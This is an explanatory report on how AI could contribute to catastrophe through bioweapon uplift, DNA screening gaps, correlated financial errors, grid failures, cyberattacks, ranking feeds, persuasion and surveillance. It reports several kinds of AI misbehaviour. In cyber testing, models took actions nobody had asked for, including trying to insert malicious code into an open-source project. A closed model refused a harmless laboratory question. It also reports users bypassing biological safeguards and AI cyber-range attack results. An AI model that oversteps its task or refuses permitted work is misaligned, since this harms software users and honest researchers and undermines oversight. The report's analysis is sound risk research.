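The disagreement is over how much of the difficulty could be overcome with advice that models can learn to give, and how much is practical skill that has to be learned by doing. The reanalysis is evidence against practical skill explaining all of the difficulty, at least for the part of the work it covers. It doesn't show that better advice would get a beginner through all the steps of an attack. A new trial could test this by giving one group current models, another group the 2025 models and a third a human expert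 to consult by text message. If the group with the expert also failed, practical skill would be the main barrier.

METR recommends running a trial about every six months. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, and developers launched four new frontier models during it. METR also wants trials of whether AI helps teams of experts, which would be harder to run. Those trials may matter more, because experts already have the tacit skill and are better at spotting wrong answers.

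### What the developers say about their own models

Leading AI companies set thresholds for dangerous abilities and promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. This is a much weaker claim than having shown that the models would provide such help. As METR explains, companies used to point to biology tests on which their models did worse than experts, but most of those tests no longer provide that reassurance.

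In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic wrote the threshold, interpreted the tests itself and had a commercial interest in the result, although a warning about its own product is unlikely to help sales.

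Safeguards inside the models also have drawbacks and gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* notes that in September 2026 Anthropic reported users who had bypassed its biological safeguards. They were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that they meant any harm.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make such safeguards less useful. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a small test in which Claude Opus 5.5 refused a harmless question about a method for preparing clinical samples, while four leading open-weight models answered it. An expert scored two of their answers at 85% and an answer from the older Claude Opus 5 at 75%. This was one question with one judge, but if open models stay this close to closed ones, a closed model's refusal will mostly inconvenience honest researchers.

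Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order custom DNA, which gives suppliers a chance to stop an attacker, however good the attacker's AI is. Software compares each order with known dangerous sequences. If it finds a match, the supplier checks who the customer is and what the DNA is for.

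As with missile warnings, most of the flags would be false because dangerous orders are rare. If 10 orders in a million were dangerous, and the software flagged 95% of these but also 1% of the harmless ones, someone would have to investigate about 10,000 orders to find 9 or 10 dangerous ones. Investigating false flags costs money and delays research.

AI design makes screening harder because a new sequence may have a dangerous function without closely resembling anything in the database. The Congressional Research Service cites a warning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that current tools could fail to detect such sequences. Screeners will need to compare each sequence with a list and also predict what it does, using the same kind of specialised model that is used for design.

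Until recently, screening in the United States was mostly voluntary. In *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, writing as the head of a DNA supplier, complains that companies that skip screening can win orders from those that do it. An attacker can also choose a supplier that doesn't screen, so even if 90% of suppliers screen their orders, the attacker's chance of being screened may be much lower than 90%.

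In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of DNA companies in calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). In their letter to the White House's science office, quoted by Senator Ossoff (2026), they warned of a real possibility that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons will "meaningfully erode".

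NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the stricter policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use NIST-verified screening software, check their customers and report suspicious orders. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

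The current US screening rules do not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and NIST may not get the money to enforce them. NTI wants Congress to extend the rules to every supplier, and bills in both chambers would make screening compulsory. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that US rules could spread abroad without a treaty because foreign suppliers want access to the American market. This would depend on how much of their business comes from American customers.

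### Restricting data, and preparing for an outbreak

Because data are scarce, developers can also limit specialised models by leaving some data out of training. Evo's developers excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants, so the models had much less information about human pathogens to learn from. Such a restriction makes a model only slightly less useful if most users work on other things. It is weaker when the missing data are public, because someone else could train a model on them. It would therefore work best for new and unusually sensitive results that laboratories have not yet published.

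According to Hindustan Times, RAND warns that no single safeguard is enough and recommends several layers, including limits on access, checks on materials and ways to detect misuse. The layers give less protection if they share weaknesses. For example, a new threat might get past all of them if they all depended on the same list of known threats.

The same models can help defenders. Fuller (2025), in *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*, the National Academies' announcement of its study, says AI can help design drugs, vaccines and other medical countermeasures. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up such research and prevent misuse, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic.

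Faster design won't be enough for defenders either. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020, but US regulators did not authorise it until December. Trials and production took most of that time. AI might shorten the trials by picking better candidates, but defenders would still have to test and manufacture the vaccine.

Earlier detection could save more lives. If cases doubled every four days, a surveillance system that detected an outbreak 12 days sooner would catch it at an eighth of the size. Learned models could search hospital records or sewage samples for unusual patterns, although many of their alarms would be false because new epidemics are rare. Officials can respond to an uncertain alarm by ordering more laboratory tests, which is far safer than putting nuclear forces on alert.

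*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports researchers' reactions to the new US policy on synthetic DNA. One of them, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, considers DNA screening necessary but only one tool among many. She wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a pandemic whether it began in nature or in a laboratory.

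## Could learning systems bring down markets, power grids or computer networks?

Hospitals and vaccine factories need electricity, working computers and a way to pay their suppliers. Learning systems could disrupt these services through shared error, a kind of correlated failure in which similar models make the same mistake at once. Someone could also use a capable model to break into the computers that run these services.

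### Ten banks and one model

Suppose ten banks each use a model that gives a false signal to sell on 1% of trading days. If the models' errors are independent, the chance that all ten banks get a false signal on the same day is 0.01^10, or 1 in 10^20. If the banks all use the same model, the chance is 1 in 100, which works out to two or three trading days a year.

| Arrangement | Chance that at least one bank errs on a given day | Chance that all ten err |
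|---|---|---|
| Ten independent models | 9.6% | 1 in 10^20 |
| Ten models, with a tenth of each one's errors coming from a shared data supplier | 8.7% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| One shared model | 1% | 1 in 100 |

The average number of mistakes is the same in all three rows, so a supervisor who tested each bank's model separately would see no difference between the three cases. Making banks use different models may not be enough to solve the problem. In the middle row, nine-tenths of the errors are independent, but all ten banks would still sell together about once every four years.

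Funds can also fail together without any false signal if they hold the same assets and have borrowed to buy them. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of shares, bought with $20 million of its own money and $80 million of loans, and its lenders let it hold shares worth at most five times its own money. If prices fall 4%, its shares are worth $96 million and its own money shrinks to $16 million. It can now hold only $80 million of shares, so it has to sell $16 million worth, whatever its model predicts. That sale pushes prices down further, and other funds with the same shares have to sell too.

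### August 2007 and May 2010

Something like this probably happened in August 2007 to quantitative funds, which choose investments by computer model. One fund lost about 30% in a week, and Goldman Sachs and outside investors then put $3 billion into it. The funds kept their holdings secret, so for *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of MIT simulated a simple strategy of buying shares that had recently done badly and betting against those that had done well. Without borrowed money, the strategy lost 6.85% from 7 to 9 August and gained 5.92% on 10 August. The main US share indexes rose on the first two of those days, so a general market fall can't explain how the losses began. Khandani and Lo thought the most likely cause was that one or more large funds had sold quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments.

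Many of these funds used simple learned models, with weights estimated from past prices. But there is no public evidence that the models all gave the same false signal. The models had picked up similar patterns from similar data, which led the funds to buy similar shares.

The crash of 6 May 2010 began with a much cruder program. According to the US securities and futures regulators' report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, an investment company used it to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. High-speed traders bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading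 raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

The futures exchange's software then stopped trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover. Some shares traded for as little as one cent during the crash, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Most prices recovered within about half an hour. Automated trading failed in this case, but the selling program followed a fixed rule. The regulators' explanation doesn't depend on learned models, although some of the high-speed firms may have used them.

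### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Language models could make shared errors more common because many companies build products on a few of them. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies made them.

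Using several suppliers may therefore protect banks less than they expect. But this evidence comes from test questions rather than trades, and in a market other investors can counteract a shared mistake. If ten banks sell shares for no good reason, an investor with a different view can profit by buying the shares. This works only if enough such investors have money to spend and are confident that the sellers are mistaken. In the flash crash of 2010, many of them withdrew until trading paused.

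Regulators have little evidence that shared error has happened on a large scale, but they also have trouble looking for it. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, lists market correlations and dependence on outside suppliers among the main AI vulnerabilities. In October 2025 it said that efforts to monitor these risks were at an early stage and that data were limited, according to Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025). The board has since finalised 12 practices for responsible AI adoption. These are useful, but they are for individual firms, and a firm could follow all of them without knowing that many of its rivals used the same model.

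The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee says advances in AI are making cyber and operational risks more prominent and deepening connections through shared technologies and providers, according to the Bank's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026). But the committee thinks firms still make only limited use of AI agents in key financial functions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). In an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 80% of firms said they used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, and only 2% had given any agents broad autonomy (firms could be in more than one group). Trading firms used more autonomous systems mainly for research, coding and surveillance, according to the Bank's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026).

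AI agents could also cause harm when they work as intended. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned that agents acting for bank customers could speed up bank runs. Even without AI agents, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in a day in March 2023. If a million agents moved their owners' savings at the first sign of trouble, each might be acting sensibly, but together they could destroy a bank that would otherwise have survived. This is a structural risk that more accurate models would not remove.

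The Bank of England is working on Project Logos, which will let central banks watch language-model agents manage portfolios in a simulated market. It is also exploring trading "kill switches", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). The five-second trading pause during the 2010 flash crash is a good argument for them. They are less suited to a bank run, because customers who can't reach their money may panic even more.

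### Would a wrong forecast black out a power grid?

Grid operators must match supply to demand every second. They forecast demand, wind and sunshine to decide which power stations to keep ready, and many use machine learning for these forecasts. Britain's operator, for example, has used a model from the non-profit Open Climate Fix that predicts solar power from satellite images.

Suppose a forecast predicts 5 gigawatts of solar power, but clouds reduce it to 3. Clouds usually take minutes or hours to arrive, so the operator can often start other power stations in time. If it doesn't, the shortage slows the generators, and the grid's frequency falls below its normal 50 cycles a second. Batteries and power stations with spare capacity then automatically supply more power. If the frequency keeps falling, relays disconnect some customers to save the rest of the grid. The relays measure the frequency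 themselves and follow fixed settings, so they still work even if every forecast is wrong.

Britain needed this protection on 9 August 2019, when an offshore wind farm and a gas power station failed at almost the same time after a lightning strike. Relays cut off about 1.1 million customers, and the network companies reconnected them all within 45 minutes. The railways took much longer to recover, because the low frequency had shut down some trains, which technicians had to restart.

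No public investigation appears to have traced a large outage to a forecast or controller based on machine learning. In the 2003 blackout in North America, which affected about 50 million people, power lines touched overgrown trees while a fault in conventional software kept alarms from reaching operators. Investigators of the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal found that rising voltage made generators disconnect one after another. This record is reassuring about the past, but it mostly covers years when grids made little use of learned control.

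Shared behaviour can strain a grid even without any learning. In July 2024, about 60 data centres in Virginia switched to backup power almost at once after a fault on a power line, because their protection systems reacted to the disturbance in the same way. Demand suddenly fell by about 1,500 megawatts. Learned controllers for cars and home batteries could also act together if they all responded to the same low price. A million 7-kilowatt car chargers switching on together would add 7 gigawatts, roughly a quarter of Britain's average demand. British rules deal with this risk by requiring smart chargers to wait a random time, up to ten minutes, so that they don't all respond at once.

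Weather forecasting is probably a more likely source of shared error, because neighbouring grids depend on the same few forecasts, which could all be wrong about an unusual storm. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run a learned model since February 2025 alongside its older physics-based model. A large difference between their forecasts is a useful warning, so grid operators would lose some protection if the Centre retired the older model.

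### How well can models attack a network?

An attacker can look for the failures that engineers have tried to prevent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well advanced models can do this on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company. Another, Cooling Tower, imitates an attack on an industrial control system, the computers that operate machinery. It has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

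| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 attempts | Not solved |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 at first, later 3 of 10 | Not solved |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The later results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gives the earlier scores for The Last Ones, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that no model had solved Cooling Tower at that point. Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison, since a model that succeeds in 6 of 10 could have a true success rate from about 26% to 88%. The trend is clearer, because no model before Mythos Preview had completed either simulation. AISI also estimated in February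 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and both models then exceeded that trend.

In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. In the framework's 2025 version, that level covered models that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI limited Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The classification is a stronger claim than AISI's May results support for the earlier models, but OpenAI was assessing its own product under its own rules.

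### What the simulated networks leave out

AISI's simulated networks were small, and the models started with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. In its first test of Mythos Preview, AISI noted that the networks had no active defenders or defensive tools and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

A rough calculation shows how much detection could matter. Suppose a model completes a 32-step attack 60% of the time when nobody is watching, and a real company has a 10% chance of detecting and stopping it at each step. The chance of escaping detection is 0.9^32, or about 3.4%, so the attack succeeds only about 2% of the time. If the attacker tries 100 such companies, the chance of at least one success rises to about 88%. That is good enough for a criminal who will take money from any company, but an attacker who wants to shut down one particular grid operator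 has a much harder task.

Industrial equipment adds to the difficulty. Real plants use machines of different makes and ages, so one seven-step simulation can't represent them all. Some plants have safety devices that work independently of software, and many let staff operate the equipment by hand. In December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine after months inside the electricity companies' networks. Crews restored the supply within about six hours by going to the substations and switching equipment manually.

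The tests may also understate what models can do, because AISI limited each attempt on its ranges to 100 million tokens (pieces of text) and thinks a higher limit would improve the results. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that models in AISI's later tests also took actions nobody had asked for, such as trying to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, expects the danger to reach essential services soon. LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause ‘bubble’ to burst* reports the centre's warning that Britain could face AI-boosted attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

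### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

The same skills help people find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and had reported 1,596 of them to the software's maintainers. AISI used several models to find and fix real faults in its own cloud platform. Dependence on shared software helps defenders as well as attackers, because each fix benefits everyone who installs the update.

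Installing so many updates is risky, though. If each one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outage, a company that installs 50 a year has a 5% chance of at least one outage that year, and a company that installs 1,000 has a 63% chance. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. The Bank of England expects faster patching to cause more errors in every scenario it considered, even the best. Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, report that the Bank also cited recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as a warning against relying on one provider.

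An attacker needs to find only one flaw that a defender has missed. For now, defenders have better access to the strongest models, but the Bank cites evidence that open-weight models may trail the best closed ones by only four to eight months. If that gap also applies to cyber skills, a model as capable as Astra could become available for anyone to download sometime between January and May 2027. Large technology companies can probably use that time to fix flaws, but a small water company with old equipment and no security staff may be unable to install an update even when one exists.

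### From a local failure to a global catastrophe

No cyberattack or market crash has come close to the thresholds for a global catastrophe. NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and disrupted companies around the world, did about $10 billion of damage by a US government estimate. That is a thousandth of the $10 trillion threshold in Bostrom and Cirkovic's definition. The shipping company Maersk rebuilt most of its network in about ten days, helped by a server in Ghana that escaped because a power cut had taken it offline.

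How long a failure lasts matters most, because backup systems can cover a short one. Batteries keep many mobile-phone masts working for a few hours, and hospital generators can run for days if someone delivers fuel. After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in 2017, the last customers waited almost a year for power. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths in about six months, or 0.09% of the population. At that rate, an equally severe disaster would have to affect about 1.1 billion people to kill a million. Puerto Rico received food, fuel and engineers from outside, so the death rate could be much higher if a failure covered a whole continent.

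To cause such a long failure, attackers would probably have to damage equipment. Replacing a large transformer can take two years or more, while engineers can reinstall software much faster. In a 2007 test, engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by sending commands to the switches that connected it to the grid. Doing the same to hundreds of machines of different designs would be far harder, although a flaw in a controller that many of them shared would make it easier.

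Failures can also spread from one sector to another. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, power companies cut electricity to some facilities that supplied gas to power stations, which made the power shortage worse. The grid operator later said the system had been less than five minutes from a total collapse. About half of Texans lost their water supply or had to boil their water, and the state counted 246 deaths. Food supplies also depend on electricity, fuel and payments. In 2021 a ransomware attack on JBS, which processed about a fifth of US beef, closed its American beef plants for a few days. World grain stocks would last roughly three and a half months, so a short interruption would not cause a global famine, but stored grain is of little use if nobody can transport it.

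An error shared by many systems seems unlikely to cause mass deaths by itself, because operators can switch off a faulty model once they notice it. It could make other disasters worse, for example if payments failed during a pandemic. A deliberate attack is more dangerous because the attacker can choose the worst moment and keep interfering with repairs.

The most plausible route to millions of deaths may be an attack that a government mistakes for preparation for nuclear war. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment argued in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) that nuclear and conventional forces share some satellites and communication systems. A state that attacked these systems to win a conventional battle could therefore appear to be blinding its enemy before a nuclear strike. In its 2018 nuclear policy, the US government said it might consider using nuclear weapons in response to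 a major non-nuclear attack on its infrastructure or warning systems.

Malware in civilian networks would be as hard to interpret as malware in a nuclear command network. In 2024, US agencies reported that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, and judged that the hackers were preparing to disrupt them in a future conflict. If criminals also broke into 100 infrastructure companies a year, about four of those intrusions would fall within any two-week crisis by chance, or about 38 if AI made such attacks ten times as common. Officials already expecting war could easily mistake them for a coordinated campaign. Keeping nuclear communications on separate networks would reduce the risk of a fatal mistake, but it would cost more, and officials would still not know who had broken into the power companies.

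## Can everyday ranking and surveillance systems raise the risk of catastrophe?

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that everyday ranking and surveillance systems are already risk factors, meaning that they make a catastrophe more likely without being catastrophes themselves. In their account, AI shifts power between states, companies and citizens, and degrades the information that people use to make decisions together. While a blackout is obvious within seconds, it could take years for people to agree that a news feed had damaged their politics, or that cameras had made them afraid to protest.

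### Two paths through a causal diagram

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present their claim in a diagram, with arrows leading from current AI, through its effects on society, to sources of existential risk such as nuclear weapons and pandemics. One path runs through social media to a badly handled pandemic, and another through surveillance to a repressive regime that nobody can remove. If permanent, such a regime would count as an existential catastrophe even if humanity survived.

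The diagram doesn't grade its arrows. The table grades the links in these two paths by the evidence available in 2026.

| Path | Link | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Feeds | Learned ranking changes which posts people see | Measured |
| Feeds | Those posts change political attitudes | Measured, with small and mixed effects |
| Feeds | Changed attitudes weaken the response to a pandemic | Plausible |
| Feeds | The weaker response turns a pandemic into an existential catastrophe | Conjectural |
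| Surveillance | Governments use predictive systems to watch citizens | Measured |
| Surveillance | This reduces protest | Measured in China |
| Surveillance | Fewer protests make a regime last much longer | Plausible |
| Surveillance | The regime becomes permanent and worldwide | Conjectural |

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call conclusions drawn from the diagram "speculative at best". They tentatively think AI's effect on rivalry between states matters most, because it feeds into most of the other risks. They are less concerned about its effect on relations between states and citizens, which leads only to the repressive regime.

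### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

Most writing about AI and existential risk focuses on a single overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent machine taking control. Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this a decisive catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* and distinguishes it from an accumulative catastrophe, in which many smaller disruptions weaken institutions, markets and trust until a shock that society could otherwise have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

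Her example is a story set in 2040. Faked evidence has made rational public debate almost impossible, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The story shows how these harms could worsen one another, but as a thought experiment it can't show that they will.

How much harm accumulates depends on how quickly a society repairs it. Suppose new disruptions do 2 points of damage to a country's institutions every year, and the country repairs a fixed share of the existing damage. If it repairs 20% a year, the damage levels off at 10 points. If it repairs only 5%, the damage heads towards 40 points and passes a breaking point of 30 after about 27 years. The yearly harm is the same in both cases, so the risk from feeds and surveillance depends heavily on how quickly their effects fade.

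### How a feed chooses posts

A feed can show a user only a few of the thousands of available posts. For each post, a learned model estimates the chance that the user will like it, reply to it or share it. The software multiplies each chance by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and puts the posts with the highest scores first.

In code that Twitter (now X) published in 2023, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply had a weight of 13.5. Suppose a calm post has a 5% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply. It scores (0.05 × 0.5) + (0.002 × 13.5) = 0.052. An infuriating post with a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores (0.02 × 0.5) + (0.01 × 13.5) = 0.145. The infuriating post ranks higher even though fewer people like it. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it. User reactions then become training data, so the feed partly creates the behaviour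 it predicts, which is another example of performative prediction.

There is some evidence that real feeds work this way. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports an experiment in which posts chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking left users with a worse view of their political opponents than posts from a chronological feed. But hostile posts may not be especially engaging. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) found that political posts on X drew more engagement than other posts, but the most hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. This suggests that engagement ranking promotes hostile posts mainly because it promotes political posts in general.

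### Experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X

During the 2020 US election, academics and Meta researchers changed what consenting users saw. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues cut the share of posts from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's politics from about 54% to 36%. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports a second experiment, which replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. Users with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but less uncivil content on Facebook.

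Piccardi and colleagues ran an experiment on X without the company's help and published the results in *Science* in 2025. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds for a week in the summer of 2024. A language model scored each political post on eight features, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved posts with at least four of these features down or up in the feed. Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

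In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid people to use either X's ranked feed or its chronological one. They analysed participants separately according to which feed they had used before (*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, 2026).

| Change to the feed | People | Length | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook: about a third less content from like-minded sources | 23,377 | 3 months | None measurable on eight outcomes |
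| Facebook and Instagram: ranking switched off | Not given here | During the 2020 election | None detectable |
| X: hostile posts moved down | 727 | 1 week | 2.1 points warmer towards the other party |
| X: hostile posts moved up | 529 | 1 week | 2.5 points colder |
| X: ranking switched on | 1,206 | About 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on policy and current events |
| X: ranking switched off | 3,759 | About 7 weeks | None comparable |

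*Numbers of people include the control groups.*

The changes of 2.1 and 2.5 points are small on a 100-point scale. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. But Piccardi and colleagues calculate that the changes equal three to three and a half years of the long-term change in how Americans feel about the other party. They surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, so they don't know how long the effect lasted.

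Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, so they could have missed an effect on Facebook slightly smaller than the one on X. The outcomes also differed. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in opinions about policy, Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine, but no significant change in hostility between the parties.

They also have a good explanation for why switching the ranking off did so little. People had started following conservative activists while on the ranked feed, and kept following them after the change. Turning off an algorithm that someone has used for years therefore doesn't reveal what it has already done to them. The result also suggests that undoing the effects of ranking can be slow even after the ranking is gone.

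### What the experiments miss, and the case of Myanmar

In these experiments, researchers changed the feeds of only a few thousand people. If ranking rewards angry posts, politicians and journalists may write more of them, and both the treatment and control groups will see them, so comparing the groups could miss this effect. The experiments also mostly lasted weeks or months. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, a set of experiments on YouTube recommendations, found minimal changes in attitudes but did not test long exposure or especially susceptible people.

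Even a few people pushed towards violence could matter a lot, because political violence doesn't require a change in the average person. If a feed pushed 1 person in 10,000 towards violence, that would be 5,000 people in a country of 50 million, but only about two in an experiment on 23,377 people.

Myanmar is the most serious case of social media contributing to mass violence. In August 2017 its army began a campaign against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh, and a UN fact-finding mission considered 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate. The mission reported in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred, in a country where most users treated it as the whole internet. Facebook admitted that year that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. In 2022 Amnesty International went further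 and argued that Facebook's algorithms had amplified posts against the Rohingya.

Soldiers spread propaganda through fake accounts, and Facebook's ranking probably gave it a larger audience, but there is no good estimate of how many people would have died without the ranking. The army carried out much of the killing, and its operations had already driven at least 200,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh in 1978, and again in 1991 and 1992, before Facebook existed.

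### Persuasion by conversation

A feed can only choose among existing posts, whereas a language model can argue with each person individually. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI and universities including Oxford, compared models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. People rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The models shifted ratings by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for elite debaters, including four world champions, and 6.9 for professional canvassers.

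The models' main advantage was probably volume. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, the models were no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false.

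In another experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to a model raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the models' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. If a campaign reached a tenth of the population with one such conversation each, average opinion would shift by about 1.3 points at first and 0.2 points months later. This fading is evidence against rapid accumulation, but people may talk to the same model every day, and nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Hackenburg and colleagues also worry that the companies supplying the models can decide which positions a model will argue for.

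### Predictive policing in Xinjiang

Surveillance systems give governments a more direct form of power, because they help officials decide whom to question or detain. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment found in 2019 that at least 75 of the 176 countries he studied, including many democracies, were using AI for surveillance.

The best-documented case is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a predictive policing system in Xinjiang, the region of north-west China where most Uyghurs live. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch examined the code of a phone app that officials used with the platform. The system combined data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and personal records, and flagged people for officials to investigate. Grounds for suspicion included using an unusual amount of electricity, avoiding the front door and having certain messaging apps.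 Much of the system seemed to run on simple rules, such as checking drivers who were not the car's registered owner, so it may have used little machine learning.

According to Chinese government documents obtained by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" camps and put another 706 in criminal detention, together 67% of those flagged. As with missile warnings, most flags for a rare crime will be false. But a government that regards wrongful detention as a minor harm will set a very low threshold for flagging people, and an inaccurate system can still frighten people into obedience.

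In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman tested whether facial recognition reduces protest by comparing Chinese government purchases with reports of local unrest. They found that local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest. They also found that good weather, which usually brings more protests, led to a smaller increase in places that had already bought more of the technology. This is fairly good evidence that the technology suppressed protest, although the news reports behind the data miss some incidents. It doesn't show that people were less discontented or that the government will last longer.

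### Could surveillance make a regime permanent?

In 1989 East Germany's Stasi had about 90,000 staff and under 200,000 informers, together roughly one for every 60 people. Automated surveillance could let a state watch its population with far fewer staff, leaving fewer people who might refuse orders. It could also identify organisers before a protest grew large enough for others to feel safe joining. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, argued that past totalitarian regimes weakened when new leaders took over and when people could see better alternatives abroad. Surveillance might help a regime prevent the first kind of weakening by detecting reformers before they rose to power.

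Most dictators who lose power are removed by insiders. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who were forced out between 1946 and 2008. About two-thirds fell to coups and about a tenth to popular uprisings. Suppose a regime has a 3% chance of falling each year, with 2 percentage points from insiders and 1 from outsiders. It has about a 5% chance of lasting a century. If surveillance eliminated the risk from outsiders, that chance would rise only to 13%. The total risk would have to fall to about 0.1% a year for the regime to have a 90% chance of lasting that long.

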